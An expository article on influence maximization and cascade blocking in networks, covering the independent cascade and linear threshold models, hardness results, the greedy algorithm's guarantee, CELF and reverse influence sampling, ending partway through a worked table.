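# Influence maximization and cascade blocking under the independent cascade and linear threshold models

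## Two models of how a cascade spreads

Influence maximization is the problem of choosing a few starting points in a network so that something spreads from them as far as possible. What spreads may be a new product, a rumour, an infection or a fault in a power grid. Cascade blocking is the problem of using limited resources to protect points or cut links so that an unwelcome cascade spreads as little as possible.

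The network is a directed graph whose nodes are people, machines or agents. An edge u→v means that u can activate v; v can activate u only if there is also an edge v→u. A node is active once it has whatever is spreading, and inactive until then. Someone first activates a seed set S of at most k nodes, where k is the budget. Activation then spreads on its own, in steps, until a step activates no new nodes. Because the outcome is random, the usual measure is the spread σ(S), the expected number of active nodes at the end, including the seeds.

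The seeder's problem is to find a set S of at most k nodes that maximizes σ(S). Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson first raised the question for marketing, where the seeds are customers who get a free sample. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos gave it this form in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), and published an expanded journal version under the same title in 2015.

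The defender takes one or more sources as given and removes at most k nodes or edges before the cascade starts, to prevent as many activations as possible in expectation. If some nodes matter more than others (a hospital's server compared with a spare laptop, for example), either side can weight each node by its importance instead of counting all nodes equally.

None of this settles how activation gets across an edge. Most of the theory uses one of two rules.

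### The independent cascade model

In the independent cascade model (IC), every edge u→v has a fixed probability.

1. At step 0 the seeds are active and every other node is inactive.
2. When a node u first becomes active, it gets a single chance to activate each neighbour v that is still inactive. The attempt succeeds with the probability on the edge u→v, whatever has happened before.
3. If the attempt succeeds, v is active from the next step on and gets its own chances. If it fails, u never tries v again.
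4. The process ends when a step brings no new activation.

Probability theorists had long studied processes of this kind under the name of interacting particle systems. The marketing researchers Jacob Goldenberg, Barak Libai and Eitan Muller brought the idea to word of mouth in 2001, though their model was not quite IC. A notebook that replicates their work, *Talk of the network*, gives their formula. A person with j informed acquaintances (weak ties) and m informed close friends (strong ties) becomes informed in a given period with probability

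1 − (1 − α)(1 − β_w)^j (1 − β_s)^m

where α is the effect of advertising, and β_w and β_s are the chances that one weak or one strong tie passes the news on. The product is the chance that every channel fails at once, and IC uses the same arithmetic. But in the 2001 model informed friends get another chance in every period, and the advertising never stops, so sooner or later everyone hears. What Goldenberg and his co-authors measured was therefore speed, the number of periods until 95% of the network knew. IC drops the advertising and allows one attempt per edge. Now a cascade can die out, and it makes sense to ask how far it gets.

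### The linear threshold model

In the linear threshold model (LT), the randomness is in the nodes rather than the edges. Each edge u→v has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights on the edges into any node sum to at most 1.

1. Before the start, each node receives a threshold, a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently of all the others.
2. At step 0 only the seeds are active.
3. At each later step, an inactive node becomes active if the weights of its active neighbours sum to at least its threshold.
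4. The process ends when a step brings no new activation.

Once the thresholds are drawn, the rest of the process is deterministic. Because the draw is uniform, if a node's active neighbours have a total weight of 0.3, the chance that they activate it is 0.3.

Thresholds come from sociology. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. He adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, in which the act was leaving a neighbourhood. Granovetter's best-known illustration is a crowd of 100 people, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold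 2 instead, only the first person would riot.

Granovetter's two crowds differ in only one person's threshold, yet one produces a riot of 100 people and the other a riot of one. In his model, thresholds are fixed and each person reacts to the crowd as a whole. The LT model adds a network and makes the thresholds random. Nobody planning a campaign knows everyone's threshold, and Granovetter's example shows that a single threshold can greatly change the outcome. Kempe and colleagues used the random draw to model this ignorance, in effect averaging over all the values the thresholds might have. They also showed that fixed thresholds make choosing whom to seed far harder.

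### Settling the chances in advance

Both rules describe a process that unfolds over time, which makes it awkward to reason about. Kempe and colleagues found a way to describe the outcome without tracking time. Before anything spreads, one draws a random subgraph of the network by keeping some edges ("live") and discarding the rest ("blocked"), then finds the nodes that the seeds can reach along live edges. If the subgraph is drawn in the right way, those nodes are the final active set.

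Under IC, each edge is live with its own probability, independently of all other edges. The original process uses an edge u→v at most once, just after u activates, so it makes no difference whether the edge's coin is flipped then or in advance. If a live path leads from a seed to some node x, each node on the path activates the next, unless another neighbour has already done so, until x is active. Conversely, if x ends up active and is not a seed, some neighbour activated it over a live edge, and tracing the activations back leads to a seed. The nodes that end up active are therefore exactly those reachable from the seeds over live edges, so if several newly active nodes try the same neighbour in the same step, the order of their attempts doesn't affect the result.

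LT needs a different draw. Each node keeps at most one incoming edge, choosing each edge with probability equal to its weight and no edge with the remaining probability. The equivalence between this draw and the threshold rule is far from obvious, and its proof conditions on the node's earlier active neighbours having failed to activate it.

Suppose a node v is still inactive after step t. Let W be the total weight of its neighbours that were active by step t − 1, and let w be the total weight of those that became active at step t. The earlier neighbours failed to activate v, so its threshold is above W. We know nothing else about the threshold, so it is uniformly distributed between W and 1. The new neighbours activate v if the threshold is at most W + w, which has probability w / (1 − W).

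In the live-edge version, we can uncover the edges gradually, checking for each node only whether its kept edge comes from a node already reached. If v is still unreached after step t, its kept edge does not come from the neighbours that make up W, which rules out a share W of the original probability. The remaining possibilities (a new neighbour, a neighbour not yet reached, or no edge at all) have a total probability of 1 − W, and the new neighbours account for w of it. The chance that v's edge comes from a new neighbour is therefore again w / (1 − W).

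Thresholds are independent across nodes, and so are the kept edges. Given the same history, both processes therefore produce each possible set of newly active nodes with the same probability. Both start from the same seeds, so by induction over the steps, their final active sets have the same distribution.

Suppose v has three neighbours with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which become active one after another. Under LT, the first activates v with probability 0.2. If it fails, v's threshold lies between 0.2 and 1, so the second succeeds with probability 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Each failure raises the next neighbour's chance of success further above its weight. Under IC, with the same three numbers as probabilities, the chances stay at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 regardless of earlier failures. All three fail with probability 0.1 under LT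 and 0.336 under IC.

The LT match is looser than the IC one in one respect. For IC, each set of coin flips gives exactly one live-edge graph and exactly one outcome. For LT only the distributions agree, and a particular draw of thresholds has no obvious partner among the live-edge graphs. For computing σ(S) that is enough. In both models σ(S) is an average over live-edge graphs X:

σ(S) = Σ_X Pr(X) · (number of nodes that S reaches in X)

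The same formula later gives a short proof that σ is submodular, meaning that an extra seed adds less when there are more seeds already.

*Limitations of Greed* (Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu, 2020) describes the LT version as a random walk run backwards. The walk starts at the node of interest and repeatedly steps to the neighbour whose edge the current node kept. It stops when it hits a seed, returns to a node it has visited, or finds no kept edge. The starting node activates exactly when the walk hits a seed. Since every node keeps at most one incoming edge, at most one live path can lead from one node to another. IC has no such limit, and the effect can already be seen in a network of four nodes.

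### Four nodes, two answers

Let the seed s have edges to a and b, and let a and b each have an edge to t. Every edge has probability 1/2 under IC and weight 1/2 under LT. In both models, a and b activate independently with probability 1/2 each, so the models can differ only at t.

| Active after the first step | Probability | Chance that t activates, IC | Chance that t activates, LT |
|---|---|---|---|
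| neither a nor b | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one of them | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| both | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| overall | 1 | 7/16 | 1/2 |

Adding up the four nodes' chances of activation gives σ({s}) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 7/16 = 2.4375 under IC, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5 under LT.

The whole gap comes from the row where both a and b are active. Under IC, they make separate attempts to activate t, and both fail a quarter of the time. Under LT, their weights add up to 1 and no threshold exceeds 1, so t always activates.

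In live-edge terms, there are two possible paths from s to t, and each is live with probability 1/4 in both models, so the expected number of live paths is 1/2. Under IC, both paths are live at once with probability 1/16. Because t can activate only once, the second path adds nothing in that case, and t activates with probability 1/2 − 1/16 = 7/16. Under LT, t keeps the edge from a or the edge from b, never both, so the two paths are never live at once and t activates with probability 1/2.

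Is that peculiar to this little network? No. Kempe and colleagues show in the 2015 version that one can write either model in the other's terms, as long as the terms are general enough. Let f(A) be the probability that a node has activated by the time all the neighbours in a set A are active and have had their effect. Under LT f(A) is the sum of their weights. Under IC it is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing. Both processes then follow a single rule: the node activates when f(A) reaches a uniform random threshold. The product form can never exceed the sum. So if both models have the same numbers on their edges and use the same thresholds, every node that activates under IC also activates under LT, and expected spread under LT is at least as large on any network. (IC and LT remain different models. Neither is a relabelling of the other.)

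On a real network the gap can be sizeable. Kempe and colleagues tested LT and IC on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. One test used LT with weights proportional to the number of joint papers. Another used a version of IC in which each edge into a node has a probability of one divided by that node's number of edges, so that on average one neighbour would succeed in activating it, as in the LT test. The cascades under IC were about 25% smaller. The curves otherwise looked much alike, even in which nodes had influence that was poorly predicted by their number of links.

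The difference between the models also matters to the defender. In the small example, cutting the edge a→t lowers t's activation probability to 1/4 and the spread to 2.25 in both models. The cut prevents 0.1875 activations under IC and 0.25 under LT. It prevents fewer under IC because the two routes to t were partly redundant there. The LT figure also assumes that the weight on b→t stays at 1/2 after the cut. If the weight from the cut edge moved to b→t instead, raising it to 1, t would activate with probability 1/2 as before, and the cut would not reduce the spread.

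### What both models take for granted

In both models an active node stays active, so they can't represent a person who stops using a product or recovers from an infection, or a machine that is repaired. Kempe and colleagues allow nodes to become inactive again by giving each one a new random threshold at every step, and they count the total number of steps that nodes spend active. They then convert this into a problem without recovery by making one copy of the network for each time step, with edges running from each copy to the next. This method works for a fixed time horizon and treats a person's thresholds at different steps as independent. Kempe and colleagues consider a strong but imperfect correlation more realistic and leave it to future work.

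Both models also assume that the planner knows which edges exist and the probability or weight on each. In their experiments, Kempe and colleagues set these values by simple rules, such as 1% or 10% on every edge, without trying to infer real influence from data.

IC allows one attempt per edge, and attempts by different neighbours are independent, so a fourth friend's recommendation has the same chance of succeeding as if it had come first. In LT, the influence of active neighbours adds up linearly. An additional active neighbour never makes a node less likely to activate in either model, so neither can represent people who drop a fashion once too many others have taken it up. Both models also assume that seeding a node always activates it, which Kempe and colleagues call "a highly simplified view" of marketing. They extend the analysis to campaigns that only raise the chance that a customer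 adopts.

If each node waits some finite time between meeting its condition and becoming active, the distribution of final active sets does not change. Delays can therefore be ignored when only the final count matters. However, σ(S) does not measure how fast a cascade spreads, which matters to a defender who needs a week to react.

### Hard problems and partial guarantees

The physicists' network has 10,748 nodes, and the largest seed sets in those experiments had 30, so there are more than 10^88 possible sets of that size. Checking them all is infeasible, which raises the question of whether a faster method can always find the best one.

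The seeder's problem is NP-hard under both models, so there is almost certainly no fast method that always solves it exactly. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast, exact method for it would also yield fast methods for a very large class of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for the hardest problems in that class. One problem in the class is to decide whether k sets from a given list can together cover every item in a collection. To turn this into the seeder's problem under IC, we make each set and each item a node and draw an edge with probability 1 from each set to each item in it. Finding the best k seeds then settles whether such a cover exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy.

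The usual approach is to accept a seed set that may not be the best, with a guarantee on how far it can fall short. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the fraction of the best possible value that it is guaranteed to reach on every input. If the best seed set would activate 1,000 nodes in expectation, an algorithm with ratio 0.5 finds one that activates at least 500 in expectation, and often more, even though the best value is unknown. But the guarantee is relative to the best value in the model, so if the edge probabilities are wrong, an algorithm can meet its guarantee and still pick poor seeds.

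For a defender, the approximation ratio usually applies to the number of activations prevented. Suppose a cascade would reach 1,000 nodes and the best plan prevents 900 of those activations, leaving 100 nodes active. An algorithm with ratio 0.5 may prevent only 450, leaving 550 nodes active, more than five times as many as under the best plan.

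## Choosing seeds one at a time and what that guarantees

The greedy algorithm is the most obvious way to choose k seeds. It starts with an empty seed set S. At each of k steps, it adds the node v with the largest gain σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S), and it never removes a seed it has chosen.

The greedy algorithm can miss the best seed set, as it does in this network of nine nodes. Nodes A, B and C have edges to six others, numbered 1 to 6, and under IC every edge has probability 1. A reaches 1, 2 and 3. B reaches 4, 5 and 6. C reaches 2, 3, 4 and 5. The budget is two seeds. Counting the seed itself, A alone activates four nodes, B four and C five, so the greedy algorithm takes C. A would then add only itself and node 1, and B only itself and node 6, so either one brings the total to 7. The best pair is A and B, which activates 8. C is not in the best pair, even though it is the best single seed, because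 A and B together reach every node that C reaches.

The loss here is one node in eight. Under IC and LT, the greedy algorithm's spread can't fall as low as a tenth of the best spread on any network, because in both models the gain from adding a seed never increases as other seeds are added.

### Gains that only shrink

Let f be a function that gives a number to every set of nodes. It is monotone if adding a node never lowers the number. It is submodular if, whenever a set T contains a set S, any further node v adds at least as much to S as it adds to T:

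f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T)

In the nine-node network, A adds 4 to the empty set and only 2 to the set {C}.

Kempe and colleagues use live-edge graphs to prove that σ is monotone and submodular. In one live-edge graph, let R(v) be the set of nodes that v reaches, including v. A seed set S activates the union of the sets R(u) over all seeds u in S, and adding v activates the nodes in R(v) outside that union. If T contains S, then T's union contains S's union, so adding v to T activates no more new nodes than adding v to S. The number of active nodes in any single live-edge graph is therefore monotone and submodular.

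The spread σ(S) is the average of these numbers over all live-edge graphs, each weighted by its probability. The probabilities don't depend on the seeds, because we draw the live edges before choosing any. The inequality holds in every graph, so it also holds for the weighted average σ.

If some nodes matter more than others, the same proof works with the total weight of the union in place of its size. It also works for any other rule that amounts to drawing live edges in advance. In an example from Kempe and colleagues, the first neighbour to try to influence a person succeeds with some fixed probability, and every later attempt fails. This is equivalent to making all of a node's incoming edges live with that probability and none of them live otherwise.

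Under LT, the count of active nodes need not be submodular once the thresholds are fixed, so we can't prove that σ is submodular by fixing the thresholds, showing that the count is submodular, and then averaging. Suppose v has two neighbours, a and b, each with weight 1/2, and v's threshold is 0.8. Seeding a alone activates only a. If b is already a seed, seeding a activates both a and v, so the gain rises from 1 to 2, which violates submodularity. With a threshold of 0.3, the gain from a falls from 2 to 1 instead. The uniform draw makes thresholds above and below 1/2 equally likely, so the gain from a averages 1.5 with or without b, and σ stays submodular. The one-edge-per-node draw avoids this problem because the count is submodular in each of its graphs.

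A planner who somehow knew that v's threshold was 0.8 would lose this property, and with it the guarantee that follows.

### The guarantee

Let OPT be the spread of the best set S* of k seeds. Suppose the greedy algorithm has chosen a set S so far, and call OPT − σ(S) the gap.

1. Add the k nodes of S* to S, one after another. Because σ is monotone, the result has a spread of at least OPT, so the k gains sum to at least the gap.
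2. By submodularity, each of these nodes would add at least as much if it joined S directly, ahead of the others.
3. These direct gains therefore also sum to at least the gap, and at least one of the k nodes has a direct gain of 1/k of the gap or more.
4. The greedy algorithm takes the node with the largest direct gain, so its next step closes at least 1/k of the gap.

After each step, at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap remains. The gap is OPT at the start, so after k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · OPT, and the greedy seeds have a spread of at least

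(1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · OPT

Choosing seeds one at a time guarantees 75% of the best spread for two seeds, about 70% for three, 65% for ten and 64% for 30. As the number of seeds k grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, where e is the base of natural logarithms, but it never drops below that for any k. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the bound for monotone submodular functions in general, decades before Kempe and colleagues applied it to networks.

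In the nine-node network, OPT is 8. The first step has to gain at least half of that, and C gains 5. The gap to OPT is now 3, so the second step has to gain at least 1.5, and it gains 2. The algorithm was guaranteed to reach at least 6 nodes and reached 7.

The same four-step argument holds if the algorithm continues past k seeds. After it has chosen 2k seeds, the gap is below 14% of OPT, so those seeds achieve at least 86% of what the best k seeds would.

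The other concerns the network at hand. By steps 1 and 2, the best spread exceeds σ(S) by at most the sum of the k largest gains available at S. After choosing C in the nine-node network, σ is 5 and the two largest gains are both 2, so no pair of seeds can activate more than 9 nodes. The greedy result of 7 is therefore at least 7/9 of the best, or about 78%, and we can work this out without finding the best pair. On a large network, such a check is often the only evidence of how close a result is to the best. Kempe and colleagues could not compute the optimum for their network of 10,748 physicists, so their experiment compares the greedy algorithm with simpler methods and doesn't show how close it came to the optimum.

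These results assume exact values of σ. If σ is estimated by repeated simulation, the guarantee becomes 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε shrinks as the estimates improve.

### Why nobody has a better guarantee under IC

Almost certainly, no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid all of the greedy algorithm's mistakes, because finding the exact optimum is NP-hard in both models. For IC, this follows from the covering construction described earlier, in which k sets can cover all n items exactly when some k seeds activate k + n nodes.

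That construction doesn't work for LT, because an item that belongs to three sets would need three incoming edges of weight 1, and the weights into a node may not sum to more than 1. Kempe and colleagues instead use Vertex Cover, the problem of deciding whether some k nodes in an undirected network include at least one end of every edge. To turn this into a seeding problem, they let each edge run in both directions and give every edge into a node v the weight 1/d, where d is the number of v's neighbours.

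A fast method for finding the best k seeds would also determine whether a vertex cover of size k exists, because the expected spread reaches the full network exactly when the seeds form a vertex cover. If they do, every unseeded node has only seeds as neighbours. Their weights sum to 1 and no threshold is higher than that, so every node activates. If the seeds miss an edge, both its ends are unseeded, and neither can activate before the other when both thresholds are close enough to 1. There is some chance of this, so the expected spread falls short of the full network. In a triangle with one seed, each of the other two nodes has weight 1/2 from the seed and 1/2 from the other. Both stay inactive if both thresholds are above 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected spread is 2.5. Two seeds cover all three edges, and the spread is 3.

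Since finding the best seeds exactly is intractable, the next question is whether an algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best spread, such as 70% or 90%. Under IC, guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e, about 63%, is NP-hard. Uriel Feige proved this limit for maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a list so that together they contain as many items as possible. Kempe and colleagues extend it to IC by adjusting the covering construction. If each item were a single node, the k seeds themselves could make up a noticeable part of the spread, so spread would not closely match coverage. They therefore make n copies of each item's node, where n is the number of items. Seeds that cover t items now activate k + n·t nodes, and since k is less than n, all the seeds together count for less than one item. An algorithm that guaranteed 64% of the best spread under IC would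 therefore guarantee about 64% of the best coverage, which is NP-hard by Feige's result.

This leaves very little room under IC, since the greedy algorithm already guarantees about 63.2% for large budgets.

The problem is hard in this construction because many candidate seeds reach some of the same nodes, and one must find the few whose reach doesn't overlap. Neither the randomness of cascades nor the estimation of σ adds to the difficulty. Every edge has probability 1, so the spread of any seed set is trivial to compute, as Liu and Tao (2026) point out in *Algorithms and Complexity of Influence Maximization on Directed Acyclic Graphs*.

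Less is known about LT. Schoenebeck and colleagues show that the greedy algorithm's guarantee can't be improved on general directed networks, but their result applies only to that algorithm. The limits that Liu and Tao report for all fast algorithms under LT are much weaker. They rule out guarantees arbitrarily close to 100%, but leave a wide range above 63% undecided.

### When influence runs both ways

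The constructions for IC depend on one-way edges, but friendship, co-authorship and much of the contact that spreads disease run both ways. Two-way edges help, at least under IC.

Khanna and Lucier's *Influence Maximization in Undirected Networks* starts from a network of three nodes. Node x has edges to y and z, each with probability 1/2. Activating y or z is worth 1, and activating x is worth 0. Seeding y and z gives the best total, 2. But seeding x alone is worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in expectation, the same as seeding y or z alone, so the greedy algorithm may start with x, and a tiny extra weight on x would ensure that it does. It then adds y, for an expected total of 1.5, which is 75% of the best and exactly the greedy guarantee for two seeds.

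If both edges run in both directions, a seed at y reaches z through x with probability 1/4, so y is worth 1.25, while x is still worth 1. The greedy algorithm takes y, then z, and gets the full 2.

The trap requires a node like x that overlaps heavily with several of the best seeds, while those seeds hardly overlap with each other. This is difficult to arrange in an undirected network under IC. Only one direction of an edge can matter in a given cascade, so a single coin flip can decide both directions, and any two nodes connected in a live-edge graph can then reach each other. If x often connects to both y and z, then y and z will tend to connect to each other through x.

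Khanna and Lucier use this to prove that the greedy algorithm guarantees 1 − 1/e + c for some constant c above zero, whatever the budget. Suppose it did no better than 1 − 1/e. Then the standard argument can have no slack, so the k best seeds, with a few exceptions, must contribute nearly equal shares and rarely connect to one another. If, after the first k/4 greedy steps, one of the remaining best seeds could still add 80% of an equal share, then every greedy step so far must have gained at least that much, and the algorithm would already be ahead of the bound. So each remaining best seed has lost more than a fifth of its share to overlap with the greedy seeds. But there are far more of these best seeds than greedy seeds, so several of them must often connect to the same greedy seed, and hence to each other. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that they rarely connect.

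There is one possible escape. A best seed and a greedy seed might connect very rarely, but in an enormous group whenever they do, so that they overlap a lot on average without connecting often. Ruling this out takes up the most technical part of the paper. The key inequality holds for any three nodes x, y and z of an undirected network, with y~z meaning that y and z are connected:

Pr(y~z) ≥ 1/4 · Pr(x~z given x~y) · Pr(x~y given x~z)

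If x is nearly always connected to both y and z or to neither, then y and z must be connected to each other fairly often, regardless of x's connections.

Khanna and Lucier did not seriously try to optimize c, and they expect that a tighter analysis would improve it significantly. They also show that, for some fraction below 100%, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than that fraction of the optimum on undirected graphs, at least when the planner may seed only certain nodes and nodes have different weights.

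LT mostly behaves differently. Schoenebeck and colleagues study undirected networks under LT in which all the edges into a node have equal weight. There the greedy guarantee exceeds 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k by at least a constant times 1/k³ and at most a constant times 1/k^0.2, so the improvement vanishes as the number of seeds k grows. If nodes differ in importance, there is no improvement.

IC and LT differ in how live connections affect each other's probability. Under IC, learning that one live connection exists can only make others more likely. Under LT, each node keeps at most one incoming edge. If u reaches v along a live path, each node after u on that path has its only incoming edge on the path. A live path from some set A to u therefore can't pass through those nodes, which makes A less likely to reach u.

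I would not plan a campaign around either bonus. They are more useful as a warning that a guarantee proved for one cascade model may not hold for the other, even on the same network.

### When influence never runs in a circle

Acyclic networks, in which no path returns to its starting point, are the opposite extreme. Citation networks come close, since papers mostly cite older papers, and so do strict hierarchies in which influence only runs downwards. The problem seems like it should be easier without feedback loops.

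Under IC, the 63% limit still applies when the graph must be acyclic, because the covering construction has edges only from sets to items and so is already acyclic.

Under LT, spread is easy to compute on acyclic networks. One can take the nodes in topological order and compute each node's chance of activation from the chances of the nodes before it. Liu and Tao prove that choosing the seeds is still hard on these networks. For some constant τ > 0, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − τ of the best spread.

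The reduction again starts from a version of Vertex Cover in which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks with a cover of size k from networks where every cover is larger by some fixed percentage. It replaces each undirected edge between u and v with four copies of a small device that has two middle nodes. Edges lead from u to the first middle node (weight 0.8), from v to the second (0.4) and from the first to the second (0.4). Each middle node has many followers that activate whenever it does. The budget allows k seeds among the original nodes plus one for each device.

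If u or v is a seed, one well-chosen seed in the middle activates one crowd for certain and the other with probability 0.8, or 1.8 crowds on average. If neither is a seed, one middle seed activates at most 1.4 crowds on average. A vertex cover of size k thus yields an average of 1.8 crowds in every device, which is 90% of all followers. When every cover is too large, a constant fraction of the devices must fall below 1.8, and Liu and Tao check that moving seeds between devices cannot make up the loss.

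The problem becomes easier on trees. If all edges point away from a single root, every node has at most one incoming edge, so IC and LT are the same process, and Liu and Tao give a fast exact algorithm that works through the tree branch by branch. If all edges point towards the root, several branches can meet at one node, and the two models differ. LT still has a fast exact algorithm, but the exact problem remains NP-hard under IC. For IC, Liu and Tao show how to get within any chosen percentage of the best solution, in time that grows only moderately as that percentage shrinks.

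### Does hardness protect a network?

Finding the k worst places for a hostile seeder to start a failure or a false rumour is NP-hard. Should that reassure the network's operator?

The hardness of finding the best k seeds gives a network's operator little protection against a hostile seeder. The seeder needs only k places that do enough damage, and the greedy algorithm finds k seeds with at least 63% of the maximum spread on every network, given good estimates of σ. With twice as many seeds, it achieves at least 86% of what the best k would do. Hardness is an obstacle only to a seeder who needs nearly the full maximum, for example because a grid survives the loss of 800 stations and the best possible attack would take out 850. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that a sufficiently damaging attack on that particular grid is hard to find.

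A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy on some networks. Cryptography relies on a much stronger assumption, that nearly every randomly generated key is hard to break. None of the results above shows that a typical social network or power grid is hard in this sense, and the nine-node example was easy to solve.

Exhaustive search is also feasible when the seed budget is small. A network of 10,748 nodes has about 58 million pairs, which are tedious but possible to check, and a hostile seeder may need no more than two seeds.

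Even rough approximation is NP-hard in some models, including those with fixed thresholds. This is still a worst-case result, so it is not a defence either.

The guarantee is more useful to a defender than the hardness result because it limits the expected damage from the worst attack with k seeds, without the defender having to find that attack. If k greedy seeds activate 1,000 nodes in expectation, that is at least 63.2% of the maximum, so no k seeds activate more than about 1,582 in expectation. Checking the largest remaining gains may lower this limit further. Both limits assume that the model and its probabilities are right.

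## Measuring spread and choosing seeds on large networks

The greedy algorithm has to compare the spread σ of many seed sets. This was easy in the earlier examples, such as the nine-node network, where every edge has probability 1 and we could simply count the nodes reached. On a large network with uncertain edges, nobody has a fast way to compute σ(S) exactly, even for a single seed. Planners therefore estimate it, and the computing time this takes limits how large a network they can handle.

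### Why exact spread is out of reach

Wei Chen and his co-authors proved in 2010 that computing σ(S) exactly is #P-hard under both IC and LT. A problem is #P-hard (read "sharp-P-hard") if a fast method for solving it would let us quickly count the solutions to any problem in NP, not just determine whether one exists.

Computing spread exactly under IC is at least as hard as counting subgraphs. If every edge has probability 1/2, a network with m edges has 2^m equally likely live-edge graphs, and the chance that a seed s activates a node t is the share of those graphs in which s reaches t. In the four-node network, that share was 7 out of 16. Counting such graphs is #P-hard in general. Anyone who could compute spread exactly could also count them, because attaching a new node to t by an edge with probability 1 raises σ({s}) by exactly t's chance of activation.

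Under LT, the spread from a seed s depends on the paths from s that never repeat a node. Each node keeps at most one incoming edge, so a node's chance of activation is the sum, over all such paths from s to it, of the product of the weights along the path. If every edge has weight w, a path with j edges adds w^j to the spread. The four-node network has one path with no edges (s itself), two with one edge and two with two edges, so σ({s}) = 1 + 2w + 2w², which is 2.5 at w = 1/2, as before. The number of paths of each length can be calculated from the exact spreads at enough different values of w. Counting these paths is #P-hard, so computing LT spread exactly is also #P-hard. LT spread is easy to compute on an acyclic network because no path there can repeat a node.

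### Estimating spread by simulation

Computing the expected spread exactly is hard, but we can estimate it by sampling. We run the cascade r times from the seed set S, count the active nodes each time, and average the counts. The average is an unbiased estimate of the expected spread, and its typical error is s/√r, where s is the standard deviation of the count from run to run. This error doesn't depend directly on the number of possible live-edge graphs, much as the error of an opinion poll barely depends on the size of the country.

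In the four-node network, s is about 1.06 under IC. With 100 runs the typical error is about 0.11, which is too large to tell IC's 2.4375 from LT's 2.5. Reducing the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many runs, so 10,000 runs bring it down to about 0.011, which is small enough to distinguish the two.

Spread is harder to estimate when it comes mostly from rare but enormous cascades. Suppose a seed's cascade dies out at once 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise activates a million nodes. The expected spread is about 1,000, but 10,000 runs will contain only about ten large cascades, and the estimate will typically be off by around 30%. With 100 runs, the planner will most likely see no large cascade and conclude that the seed is harmless, which is a worse error for a defender than overestimating the spread.

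The greedy algorithm needs many such estimates. Tang, Xiao and Shi (2014), in *Influence Maximization*, give its running time as O(kmnr), where O(·) leaves out constant factors. The algorithm goes through k rounds, tests up to n candidate nodes in each round, simulates r cascades per candidate, and checks up to m edges in each simulation. Kempe and colleagues suggested 10,000 simulations per candidate, and most later work used similar numbers without formally analyzing how accurate the estimates would be. On the physicists' network, choosing 30 seeds this way takes about 3.2 billion simulated cascades. According to Tang and colleagues, the method takes days even on networks with only a few thousand nodes and edges.

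### Not recomputing what cannot win

Most of that work goes into evaluating candidates that had no chance of being chosen. In 2007, Jure Leskovec and colleagues removed much of it with CELF, an algorithm they designed for placing sensors. Because σ is submodular, a candidate's gain computed in an earlier round is an upper bound on its current gain.

CELF keeps all candidates in a list sorted by their last computed gain. In each round, it recomputes the gain of the top node and moves the node to its new place in the list. If the node is still on top, it becomes the next seed, because every other node's gain is at most its old value, which is no higher than the top node's new gain. Otherwise, CELF repeats this with the new top node.

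In the nine-node network, the starting gains are 5 for C, 4 each for A and B, and 1 for each of the six others. After choosing C, CELF recomputes the gains of A and then B, and gets 2 for both. No other node's old gain exceeds 1, so either A or B is the right choice, and CELF does not recompute the other six. It computes 11 gains in total, while the plain version would compute 17.

Noise can undermine this. If each gain is estimated from a separate set of simulations, a low estimate may place a good node far down the list, and the algorithm may never re-evaluate it. Drawing the r live-edge graphs once and using them for every seed set avoids this problem. The average spread over these fixed graphs is submodular, so a node's earlier gain is an upper bound on its current gain in the sample. Under LT, this works with live-edge graphs in which each node keeps at most one incoming edge, but not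 with sampled thresholds.

CELF returns the same seeds as the greedy algorithm, often much sooner. But it still has to compute every node's gain before it can choose the first seed. With a million nodes and 10,000 runs per node, this step requires simulating ten billion cascades.

### Running the cascade backwards

Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012) introduced reverse influence sampling in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*. Their method repeatedly picks a node at random and finds which candidates would have activated it, instead of estimating how many nodes each candidate would activate. A candidate that turns up often must be influential.

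1. Pick a target node t uniformly at random.
2. Search backwards from t. For each edge into t, flip a coin with that edge's probability, and if the edge is live, add the node at its other end. Do the same for every node added, until the search finds no new nodes.
3. Store all the nodes found, including t. They form a reverse-reachable set, or RR set.
4. Repeat until there are enough RR sets.
5. Choose as the first seed the node that appears in the most RR sets. Cross out those sets, choose the node that appears in the most remaining ones, and go on until there are k seeds.

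Under LT, the search in step 2 keeps at most one incoming edge per node, so it becomes the backward walk described earlier, and the RR set consists of the nodes the walk visits.

Why does this measure spread? Say that a seed set S hits an RR set if they share at least one node. Fix one live-edge graph X and a target t. The RR set of t contains exactly the nodes that can reach t in X, so S hits it exactly when some seed reaches t, which means exactly when t ends up active. Since t is a uniformly random node, the chance of this is the number of nodes that S reaches in X, divided by n. Averaging over all live-edge graphs turns that number into σ(S), and so

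Pr(S hits a random RR set) = σ(S) / n

The search flips coins only for the edges it meets, but that makes no difference, because the remaining edges cannot affect who reaches t.

In the nine-node network every edge is certain, so each target has just one possible RR set.

| Target | RR set | Hit by A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | yes |
| B | B | yes |
| C | C | no |
| 1 | 1, A | yes |
| 2 | 2, A, C | yes |
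| 3 | 3, A, C | yes |
| 4 | 4, B, C | yes |
| 5 | 5, B, C | yes |
| 6 | 6, B | yes |

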